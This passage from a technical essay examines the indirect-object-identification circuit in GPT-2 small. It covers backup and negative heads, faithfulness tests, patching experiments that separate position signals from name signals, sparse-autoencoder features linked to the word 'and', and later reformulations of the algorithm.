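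Wang and colleagues speculated that these Negative Name Movers help the model hedge, since confident wrong predictions are heavily penalized in training. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on a large sample of web text and traced this behavior to a general function. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". When the team removed everything 10.7 does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

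The Name Movers predict "Mary" on IOI. Because "Mary" is already in the prompt, head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word. Copying is correct on IOI, so an algorithm written only for this task doesn't need the head.

### Heads that take over

Because every class had several members, the team knocked out all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the first stage of path patching on the altered model and found that other heads in layers 9 to 11 now pushed the output towards the IO name. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

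Before the knockout, the eight Backup Name Mover Heads behave in four different ways. Four act like weaker Name Movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with redundant parts, but they left the question open.

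Part of the recovery comes from the negative heads. Without the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the knockout, as a share of the total change across all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

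Two 2026 papers reached different views of the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues) treats them as dormant. In its experiments, removing the three Name Movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response helps preserve the behaviour.

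Gong and colleagues also asked whether a researcher could find the backup heads without knowing them in advance. Their method ranks each head by how much more damage its removal does once the Name Movers are gone than in the intact model. The chance that this ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head was 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether this was a general reaction to damage, they repeated the test, replacing the Name Movers with 16 other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the harm their removal caused. Removing those sets did not reveal the backup heads (the score was 0.40, where 0.5 is chance).

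Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backup heads do not switch on at all. Deleting a component only shows two states, present and absent, and cannot distinguish a head that wakes up from one that was always responding in proportion. They therefore changed the Name Movers' signal gradually. They filled each template twice, with the two names exchanged, and set 9.6 and 9.9 to values between their outputs on the two prompts. A dose λ of 1 is the normal output, 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither name, and −1 is the output from the exchanged prompt. They then measured what each later head contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

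contribution(λ) = own + γ × λ

If γ is negative, the head contributes more as the Name Movers' signal weakens. If the head switched on only after the Name Movers failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump.

Their intervention could affect ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of them followed the line, all with negative γ. Head 10.7 had by far the largest γ in magnitude, at −0.89, while the largest among the eight published backup heads was −0.13, for 11.2. Four of those eight followed the line. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and the intervention could not affect 9.0 and 9.7 because they share a layer with the two altered heads. On this account, the opposition is already present in the intact model, and removing the Name Movers ends it.

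These results are inconclusive. Gong and colleagues measured a contribution of 0.57 from the backup heads before any damage, so these heads are not fully dormant. But the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues found for them are too small to explain a rise from 0.57 to 1.68. The two teams measured contributions differently, and Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 in place, so their results are not directly comparable. The extra doses used to test the straight-line fit lay between the doses used to make it, so the test shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out a gentle curve.

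Knocking out the Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) does not remove the third step, because other heads can still perform it. Step 3 is therefore located in those three heads only in the undamaged model. The head groups are stable enough that other researchers now use them as a test bed. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions, again reproduced the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups.

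### The MLPs

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only they can move information between words, and left the 12 MLPs running. In an appendix, they report that knocking out the first MLP made the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP made little difference, but knocking out all eleven after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1.

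The first MLP may matter for reasons that have little to do with IOI. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective representation of each word, which later heads read, so removing it probably disrupts most tasks. The other eleven MLPs are harder to dismiss, because the model can do without any one of them but fails when all eleven are removed. Neither the circuit nor the three steps explain what they contribute. Every score for the circuit therefore measures the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

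### Three tests of the circuit

To evaluate the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K also knocked out. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K in the circuit.
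- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

On faithfulness, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

Completeness tests whether a proposed circuit leaves out redundant parts of the model. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to get the answer. A proposed circuit that includes only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. But knocking out that sub-circuit leaves the proposed circuit with nothing while the full model still works, which shows that the circuit is missing something. The backup heads are a real example of this redundancy.

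The circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so the team tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and both gave small gaps. They then searched for subsets with large gaps, building each one up a head at a time by adding whichever of a few random candidates widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One of these subsets was 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, which mixes Name Movers, Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The large gaps show that the circuit is incomplete, but the team could not interpret the subsets and so does not know what is missing.

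Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some only just. The circuit depends on some classes of head more than others. Removing all four S-Inhibition Heads leaves a logit difference of 0.24, almost no preference between the names. Removing the three Duplicate Token Heads leaves 0.60 and removing the four Induction Heads leaves 0.97, but removing the three Name Movers leaves 2.11. The score ignores sign, so a head can pass even if removing it raises the logit difference. Head 9.6 passes this way, since removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

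The same table lists 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74% of the full model's score, not 87%. Different prompt samples might explain the discrepancy.

### What the 87% depends on

Miller and colleagues re-ran the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves many connections outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave "Mary" a larger advantage than the full model does. The score fell when they replaced the outputs of outside heads with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average, and rose when they averaged over more prompts.

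The order of the arithmetic also matters. Wang and colleagues divided one average by another:

average logit difference of the circuit ÷ average logit difference of the model

Computing the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives a substantially higher result. Scores for individual prompts vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many single prompts. They also found that BABA prompts score consistently higher than ABBA prompts. The three steps treat the two orders identically, so this is a small sign that the order of the names affects the heads.

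Variengien, one of the original paper's authors, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Redwood Research developed after the IOI work. It replaces the input to every path outside the hypothesis with a different prompt, here one from the same template with other names. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when all MLPs were allowed on every path, and 22% when only direct connections between the circuit's heads were allowed. In both cases the standard deviation was larger than the average. Variengien attributed the drop from the original test's 87% to two causes. Swapping in other prompts is more destructive than averaging, and causal scrubbing checks paths as well as heads. In the original test, the Name Movers could still receive the Induction Heads' output directly, although the circuit has no such connection. Variengien concluded that the explanation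 was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. Variengien also concluded that many other paths matter, though nobody can yet describe them briefly.

### Why a faithful circuit does not confirm the algorithm

Even a score of 100% on the strictest of these tests would be little evidence that the heads carry out the three steps. F(C) measures whether a set of heads is enough to produce the preference for "Mary". It does not measure whether the heads list the names, find the duplicate and remove it, so a circuit would get the same score whichever rule its heads followed to produce that preference.

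Different circuits can also get similar scores. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The smaller circuit did worse only on the completeness test, and even there the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

The checks on individual heads are better evidence for the algorithm, because they test what the heads do. The copy score supports the third step, and the random-token test shows that the Duplicate Token Heads detect repetition. The second step is less certain. Patching shows that the S-Inhibition Heads keep the Name Movers' attention away from "John", but the faithfulness test doesn't show whether they pass on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. In that test the heads run on the real prompt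 and produce their normal output, so the circuit would keep the same 87% in either case.

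## Separating the name signal from the position signal

Wang and colleagues found that the four S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John", and that their output makes the Name Movers attend less to the first one. In the first appendix of their paper, they then separated two signals in this output by changing one while keeping the other fixed. The token signal carries the name John and makes the Name Movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the place where John first appeared and makes them attend less to that place, whatever name is there.

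On an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals steer attention away from the first "John", so observing the model on such prompts can't distinguish them. Separating them requires replacing the heads' output with their output on a different sentence.

### Six source prompts

The base prompt is the example sentence about Mary and John, which stands in the first row of the table below. The team edited it in three ways:

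- Random names. Every name becomes a random one, with the same replacement for both mentions of John. The repeated name still comes second in the opening pair, but it is no longer anyone in the base prompt.
- Swapped places. Mary and the first "John" trade places. John is still the giver but now comes first.
- New giver. Mary gives the drink instead of John. The repeated name is now Mary, and because Mary came first, the place changes as well.

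Combining these edits gives six source prompts, counting the unedited sentence. For each one, the team saved the output of the four S-Inhibition Heads, then ran the base prompt with that output in place of the heads' own and let everything downstream compute normally. They used activation patching rather than path patching because the Name Movers, their backups and the negative heads affect one another, and path patching would have removed those interactions.

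The logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's, whichever names the source prompt contains. A purely name-based algorithm avoids the name that the patched output carries, and a purely place-based one avoids the place. They make these predictions for the base prompt:

| Source prompt | Name carried | Place carried | Name-based answer | Place-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | second | Mary | Mary |
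| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Bob | second | no preference | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | second | John | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | first | Mary | John |
| When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Bob | first | no preference | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary | first | John | John |

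The "no preference" entries come from the gap shown by the earlier Alice and Bob example. Removing Bob eliminates neither Mary nor John, so the natural prediction is a logit difference near zero.

### Results

Wang and colleagues measured these average logit differences:

| | Place kept | Place inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

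The sign matches the position signal in all six cells. The two most informative cells are those where the algorithms predict opposite answers. When the patched output carried the name Mary and the second position, a name-based algorithm would have switched to John, but the model still favored Mary by 1.77. When the output carried the name John and the first position, a name-based algorithm would have stayed with Mary, but the model made John about 2.7 times as probable as Mary.

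The position-based algorithm always picks the right name but gets the size of the logit difference wrong. It predicts the same value throughout each column because the position signal is constant there. The measured logit difference falls by 1.78 in the left column and 2.17 in the right as the name signal goes from kept to inverted. So the heads pass on both signals, and the position signal matters more. Inverting it changes the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, depending on the row, which is more than twice the effect of inverting the name signal.

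With a random name, the heads carry no useful information about which name is repeated, yet the logit difference is still 2.45, 69% of its normal value. On a single prompt, this difference would make Mary about 12 times as probable as John. If the model stored only the repeated name, as the three steps suggest, it would have no information left for choosing between the two names.

No condition in the experiment isolates the name signal. The team could make the name irrelevant by choosing one from outside the sentence, but in these templates a repeated name must have come either first or second, so neither position is neutral. The closest substitute is the average of the two cells in the top row, 1.28, in which the effects of the opposite positions roughly cancel out.

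When both signals were wrong, the Name Movers attended to the first "John" and copied it. When the names were random but the position signal was correct, their attention shifted only part of the way. The team concluded that the two signals together account for the whole average difference between the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

These figures are averages over many prompts, so they do not show how often the model's answer follows position on individual prompts. A mean of −0.99 could include a fair number of prompts on which the model still favored Mary. Interchange intervention accuracy, the earlier measure, counts prompts one at a time.

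### The linear fit

Wang and colleagues summarised the table in one equation. S_pos is 1 if the place is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. S_tok is 1 if the name is the original one, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. Then:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

| Name | Place | Calculation | Fitted | Observed | Observed minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 2.31 + 0.99 | 3.30 | 3.55 | +0.25 |
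| random | kept | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.45 | +0.14 |
| inverted | kept | 2.31 − 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.77 | +0.45 |
| kept | inverted | −2.31 + 0.99 | −1.32 | −0.99 | +0.33 |
| random | inverted | −2.31 | −2.31 | −1.96 | +0.35 |
| inverted | inverted | −2.31 − 0.99 | −3.30 | −3.16 | +0.14 |

The observed value is above the fitted one in all six cells, by 0.28 on average, so the equation lacks a constant. The team reported a mean error of 7% of the baseline logit difference (the rounded figures give just under 8%). That makes the fit look good, but an average error size doesn't show that the errors all have the same sign.

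Adding a constant of 0.28 does not change the two coefficients, because the design is balanced, with each setting of the name signal occurring once with each setting of the position signal. The mean error falls from 0.28 to 0.10, about 3% of the baseline, and the largest single error is 0.17. With the constant included, the two signals are nearly additive. Each shifts the logit difference by about the same amount regardless of the other's setting, as if the Name Movers summed the two signals instead of relying on one and falling back on the other.

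The constant is a small preference for Mary that does not depend on what the S-Inhibition Heads write. The patch replaced the output of only four heads, and the rest of the model still processed the original sentence, so any other path by which the repetition of John favors Mary would have remained. The constant is close to the 0.24 that remained when the team removed the S-Inhibition Heads from the isolated circuit. This could be a coincidence, because that test also ablated everything outside the circuit.

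Mueller and colleagues later reused the equation as the basis of a causal model of the task.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the first "John" but attend to the second, so some earlier component must have written that position into the residual stream at the second "John". The Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads are the obvious candidates, because both act at the second "John" and attend to positions that depend on where the first one is.

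Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the output of both classes together and comparing the drop in logit difference with the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. The drop was at least 88% as large when the replacement output came from sentences with an altered position signal, and less than 8% as large when it came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place.

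So the heads that detect the repetition supply the position signal and almost none of the name signal. This is surprising on a literal reading of the three steps, because these heads seem to compute the set of duplicated names. The S-Inhibition Heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", which they attend to, so no earlier head has to look back through the sentence for it. The position signal depends on an earlier part of the text, so an earlier head does have to look back for it.

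The team suspected that the three fuzzy heads amplify the position signal by drawing more attention to the second "John".

None of this shows what form the signal takes. The simplest possibility is that the Duplicate Token Heads copy the learned position vector of the first "John" to the second. When a reader asked about this, Variengien replied that the signal was "not as straightforward as a projection of its positional embedding".

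### What "position" could mean

In the six-prompt experiment, swapping John and Mary changes several things at once. John's first mention moves to a different absolute position, and its distance from the second mention changes from six tokens in "When Mary and John went to the store, John" to eight in "When John and Mary went to the store, John". John also becomes the first name in the pair instead of the second, and comes before "and" instead of after it. The experiment shows that the heads carry at least one of these facts, but not which.

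Wang and colleagues said they did not have a complete answer, and listed the question among the most interesting ones for future work. They expected most of the signal to be the relative distance between the two mentions of John. Earlier research on Induction Heads had found models doing this kind of arithmetic on positions, in effect storing how many words back an earlier mention was.

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports one test of whether the position signal encodes the distance between the two Johns. The test replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' output with their output on prompts with a longer opening, which moves every name later in the text but keeps that distance the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. A signal that held John's absolute position would have pointed to the wrong word, so this rules out absolute position as the main content. The result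 fits a distance signal, but it also fits a signal recording whether John came first or second in the pair of names, or which side of "and" John was on.

Later researchers generally described the position signal in terms of order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, interpreted its dominant part as a signal not to attend to the name in the first (or second) position, which in effect detects whether the prompt is ABBA or BABA. Mueller and colleagues also defined position as first or second.

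No analysis of the original prompts can distinguish the effect of name order from the effect of the word "and". All 15 templates join the two names with "and", as in "After John and Mary went to the" and "Friends John and Mary found a", so the first name always comes right before "and".

### Three features in layer 5

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) analysed the signal in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, and researchers identify that property by reading the passages where the feature is most active.

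The team trained one autoencoder on the attention output of each layer. They focused on layers 5 and 6, which contain the Induction Heads, and began with layer 5. Its dictionary has 49,152 features, and hundreds of them were active at the second "John" on at least one IOI prompt. To find the ones that mattered, the team rewrote the layer's output as a sum of features plus whatever the autoencoder did not capture, then removed the features one at a time.

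Only three features lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing what the dictionary did not capture had a minor effect by comparison, so the dictionary captured most of what the task needed. Path patching from the features into the S-Inhibition Heads' values identified the same three, which links them to the route found in the 2022 work.

All three features are active on repeated words and depend on an "and" near the earlier mention. Two of them matter on BABA prompts and seem to respond to repeated words whose first mention came before "and". The third matters on ABBA prompts and seems to respond to repeated words whose first mention came after "and".

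The team was not looking for similar features in other layers, but found them when ranking features by their effect at the second "John". Layer 6 has two features that respond to a repeated word whose earlier mention came before "and", and one of them is specific to names. Layer 3, which contains a Duplicate Token Head, has one that responds to repeated words whose earlier mention came after "and" or "or". This feature is not confined to sentences about two people. Its strongest examples in ordinary web text include a repeat of "unusual" in a passage about "dangerous and unusual weapons" and a repeat of "Dagger" after "Cloak & Dagger".

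Descriptions like these depend on a researcher's reading of example passages, which can be wrong. The autoencoders for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's behaviour on IOI, but those for layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads are, caused a notable drop in the logit difference. The team therefore could not follow the features through the entire circuit, and tested the idea about "and" with experiments that do not use autoencoders.

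### Two tests of "and"

Kissane and colleagues patched the whole attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", using altered prompts that kept or removed one possible meaning of "position" at a time.

One set of altered prompts kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but changed almost everything else. The team replaced the names with random ones, put a filler sentence at the start to shift the absolute positions, and added filler between the two mentions of the repeated name to change the distance between them. For the example sentence, this would give something like "It was a nice day. When Alice and Bob went to the big new store on the corner, Bob gave a drink to". The patched model kept 93% of its logit difference.

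The other set changed a single word, as in "When Mary alongside John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The names, absolute positions, distance and order are the same as in the base prompt. On these prompts, the patched model kept only 43%.

The percentages use a scale where 100% is the model's normal logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when the output of these layers at the second "John" is set to zero, so a score of 43% does not mean that the logit difference fell to 43% of 3.55.

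Here is what each reading of "position" predicts for these tests and for the longer-opening test of 2022:

| What the signal might record | Longer opening | Names, positions and distance changed | Only "and" changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of the first mention | falls | falls | no change |
| Distance between the two mentions | no change | falls | no change |
| First or second in the pair | no change | no change | no change |
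| Before or after "and" | no change | no change | falls |
| Observed | 3.56 to 3.57 | 93% kept | 43% kept |

Only the last reading fits all three results. The 93% result is strong evidence against the distance guess, because a signal that counted words between the two Johns would have sent the Name Movers to the wrong place once the filler was added. It doesn't distinguish order from "and", since the altered prompts preserved both. The "alongside" test does, because swapping the conjunction should have made no difference if the heads recorded only that John was the second name.

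The choice of "alongside" was not a lucky one. The team repeated the test with five other replacements, and all of them did damage:

| Replacement for "and" | Share of logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

The average is 42%. (The 43% and 44% for "alongside" are the same result to within rounding.)

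### The remaining 43%

If the side of "and" were the whole signal, and "alongside" removed it completely, the score should have been close to 0%. The test that scored 93% changed the names, the absolute positions and the distance together, so these cues cannot be supplying much of the remaining 43% unless they back one another up in some complicated way. At least three other explanations are possible.

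The scale may inflate the 43%. Setting a layer's output to zero removes everything the layer writes, including information unrelated to John's position, such as the fact that a word is repeated. Patching from an "alongside" prompt restores that general information, which then counts as recovery. Kissane and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that some researchers would consider zero too harsh a baseline. The figure might well have been smaller if they had measured from an average output instead.

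The replacement words may not fully remove the signal. "Plus", which joins two names much as "and" does, kept the most of it, and "including", which suggests that one person belongs to a group, kept the least. The heads seem to respond to conjunctions in general, and most strongly to "and". The layer-3 feature that responds to "or" and "&" is consistent with this. However, six words are too few to establish it, and "with" and "alongside", which are close in meaning to each other, kept a middling amount at most.

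Alternatively, the heads may carry some information about order in addition to the side of "and". Both tests kept the names in their original order, so neither limits how much order contributes. Neither experiment included a prompt that would measure this, one that uses "alongside" and also swaps the names, as in "When John alongside Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the logit difference fell well below its level for "alongside" with the names in their original order, the heads would be carrying something about order that does not depend on "and".

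### Different cues for the two orders

Kissane and colleagues also used their autoencoders to show how later heads use the signal, and the mechanism differs slightly from what the name "S-Inhibition" suggests. They took one S-Inhibition Head, 8.6, and one Name Mover, 9.9, and asked which features from layer 5, once 8.6 had moved them to END, raised or lowered 9.9's attention to the second name in the pair. On the key side, two features that mark a name as following "and" accounted for most of the effect.

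On ABBA prompts, where the second name is the repeated one, these features lowered the attention to it, which is the inhibition the 2022 account describes. On BABA prompts, where the second name is the right answer, they raised the attention to it. In the BABA sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name's position before "and" increases attention to the name after "and", so the head partly boosts Mary as well as suppressing John.

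Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. Pairs involving something the autoencoders missed explained about 15%. The analysis covers one path through two heads, so its results may not hold for the other S-Inhibition Heads.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) independently found something similar in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They used their own autoencoders, and a variant that replaces the MLPs, to break GPT-2 small's computation into features and trace which ones led to the answer. They compared "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence with the first two names swapped, and found that the same attention heads were involved in both but the features were completely different.

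Their account of the BABA sentence, which starts "When John and Mary", goes as follows:

1. "Mary" activates a feature for an entity that comes right after "and".
2. The second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the score of "and" as the next word, because "and" followed "John" the first time.
3. The final "to" picks this up, along with the information that there is an entity after an "and".
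4. The Name Movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

This suggests how an Induction Head's output can serve as a pointer to a position, a question Wang and colleagues left open. The word after the first "John" is always "and" in a BABA prompt, while in an ABBA prompt it is usually a verb, such as "went", "had" or "found". A head that only copies forward the word after the first "John" would therefore write "and" for BABA prompts and something else for ABBA prompts, without doing any arithmetic on positions.

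How the ABBA order works is less clear. According to Ge and colleagues, the repeated "John" suppresses the model's search for an entity after "and", so the model looks instead for a feature marking the likely main topic of the text, which "Mary" activates. They call their interpretation of the BABA sentence "non-rigorous". It rests on two sentences, and they did not test it by changing the "and". It still independently supports the idea that "and" matters, because a different team reached it with a different method for tracing features. Kissane and colleagues also credit Keith Wynroe with independent, related observations about the circuit, but do not describe them, so they are hard to weigh.

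Both of these studies rely on sparse autoencoders trained on the same model, so they could share the autoencoders' flaws. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method without autoencoders, ACC++, which splits an attention head's query and key matrices into pairs of matching directions. For one word that the head attends to in one prompt, ACC++ finds the earlier components that write along those directions and removes the most influential ones until the head no longer attends to that word. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt, so its results do not depend on choosing the right word to change.

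The researchers traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits fell cleanly into two clusters, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA. Which of the 15 templates a prompt used made no clear difference within a cluster. Many signals were common to both clusters, but those reaching Name Mover 9.9 pointed in roughly opposite directions for the two orders, although they arrived at the same word.

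In a typical BABA circuit, for "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions matched. Heads 8.6 and 9.9 did much the same thing in the autoencoder analysis. The typical ABBA circuit didn't mark the right answer this way, and relied on vaguer cues about words in parallel or repeated structures.

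The agreement on BABA is the best independent evidence so far that the position signal depends on the structure of the pair rather than on a count of words. It also fits the earlier finding that the isolated circuit scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones, if a signal toward the right name works better than a signal against the wrong one. That connection is speculative, because no experiment here links the two.

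The feature descriptions are weaker evidence than the clusters. A language model wrote them after seeing the passages where each signal was strongest, and a language model also judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had descriptions that fitted better than chance in a statistical test, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions "suggestive but not conclusive". The description "second item in a parallel pair" also fits both readings that the 2024 tests leave open, since Kelly is both the second of two names and the name after "and". Separating those readings would require tracing prompts such as "Jack alongside Kelly" to check whether the four heads still mark "Kelly" in the same way.

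## Rewriting the algorithm with position as a variable

The S-Inhibition Heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", so an algorithm whose variables hold names describes them poorly. Later researchers wrote versions with position as a variable, then searched for that variable in the network's activations. Confirming that they had found it was harder than writing the algorithm, because a powerful enough search method will find a variable whether or not the network uses it.

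### Three redefined algorithms

The simplest version comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. It is the earlier "other place" rule, written with one yes/no variable, here called `S_first`:

```
pair    : the two names in the opening clause, in order
S_first : true if the repeated name is the first of the pair, else false

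answer  = second name of the pair if S_first is true, else the first name
```

In the example sentence, John is the second name, so `S_first` is false and the answer is the first name, Mary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already searched for the same binary variable in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the paper Wu and colleagues were replying to.

Unlike the toy rule about *Names* and *Repeated*, this version still gives an answer when the source prompt is about Alice and Bob, because `S_first` means the same thing in every prompt. In all six conditions of the 2022 experiment, the rule also picks the name that the network favoured on average.

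*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the sentence's pattern, ABAB or ABBA, as the variable. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Here A is the name mentioned first, whereas in Wang and colleagues' labels A is always the IO name.

| Prompt | Wang and colleagues | Pattern variable | `S_first` | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then John | ABBA | ABBA | false | first name |
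| John and Mary, then John | BABA | ABAB | true | second name |

The pattern variable and `S_first` are therefore the same variable, so no experiment on the templates could distinguish them.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues kept two variables: S_Tok, which holds the name of S, and S_Pos, which holds its position, first or second. The algorithm outputs a predicted logit difference, which it computes from the two variables with a linear formula.

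| Algorithm | Variables and their values | Output | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps (2022) | the duplicated name: any first name | the name that remains | why changing only the place flips the network's preference |
| Place of S | `S_first`: true or false | the other name of the pair | how the network detects the repetition; why changing only the name shrinks the logit difference |
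| Sentence pattern | ABAB or ABBA | B for ABAB, A for ABBA | the same as for the place of S |
| Name and place | S_Tok: a name; S_Pos: first or second | a logit difference | which name the network outputs; why the logit difference varies between prompts |

The one-variable versions are shorter than the three-step algorithm partly because they leave one operation implicit. Setting `S_first` requires knowing which name is repeated. The three-step algorithm lists finding that name as a separate step, while the one-variable versions include it in the rule for setting the variable. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads find the repeated name, so a one-variable algorithm describes the heads from layer 7 onwards but is of little use for describing the earlier ones.

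It is also a guess that the heads register whether S comes first. The tests with "alongside" suggest that it matters which side of "and" a name is on, and on the templates a variable for whether S comes before or after "and" always has the same value as `S_first`.

### The two-variable version in numbers

Mueller and colleagues repeated the 2022 patching experiment on their own prompts, which they generated from 43 templates and 166 first names. They fitted this formula:

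logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × place signal + 0.768 × name signal

Each signal is 1 or −1, as in the 2022 fit. The weights are slightly smaller than the 2022 values of 2.31 and 0.99, but their ratio is similar, at 2.6 to 1 compared with 2.3 to 1 in 2022.

| Name | Place | Calculation | Predicted | Measured in 2022, on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.048 + 2.005 + 0.768 | 2.82 | 3.55 |
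| inverted | kept | 0.048 + 2.005 − 0.768 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| kept | inverted | 0.048 − 2.005 + 0.768 | −1.19 | −0.99 |
| inverted | inverted | 0.048 − 2.005 − 0.768 | −2.73 | −3.16 |

In every row, position determines the sign, so the two-variable algorithm always picks the same name as `S_first`. Its extra variable changes only the margin.

An algorithm that outputs a margin mostly doesn't describe how the network finds the answer. The output rule compares S_Tok and S_Pos with the text to see whether either has been inverted, which requires working out which name is repeated and where it stood. That is already most of the task. On an unaltered prompt both variables always match, so the algorithm returns 2.82 for every sentence and never outputs the answer, "Mary". Computing the logit difference also requires already knowing which name is the IO. The formula summarises well what happens when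 an experimenter intervenes on the S-Inhibition Heads, but it can't be used to complete a sentence.

The algorithm would output a name if it started both names of the pair at the same score, subtracted 2.005 from whichever name is at S_Pos and 0.768 from whichever name equals S_Tok, and then chose the name with the higher score. With nothing altered, John loses 2.773 and Mary loses nothing. With the position inverted, Mary loses 2.005 and John loses 0.768, so Mary's score minus John's is −1.24. These differences match the predictions in the table, apart from the constant of 0.048.

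The repaired rule also handles names from outside the sentence. If S_Tok is Bob, the rule subtracts 0.768 from neither Mary nor John, which matches the value of 0 that Wang and colleagues gave to random names. Mueller and colleagues left that condition out. Read literally, their rule would count Bob as a mismatch and treat him like Mary, although in Wang and colleagues' 2022 experiments a random name lowered the logit difference by 1.10 and an inverted name lowered it by 1.78.

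### Checking the altered prompts

The descriptions of the altered prompts in MIB's appendix don't match the sentences. The appendix names each prompt after the words that are swapped. In its example, Nick and John spend time at a car dealership and Nick offers somebody a nail, so S is Nick, who is named first.

| Altered prompt | Opening names, then giver | Repeated name and place | What actually changes | The appendix's description |
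|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Nick and John, then Nick | Nick, first | nothing | nothing |
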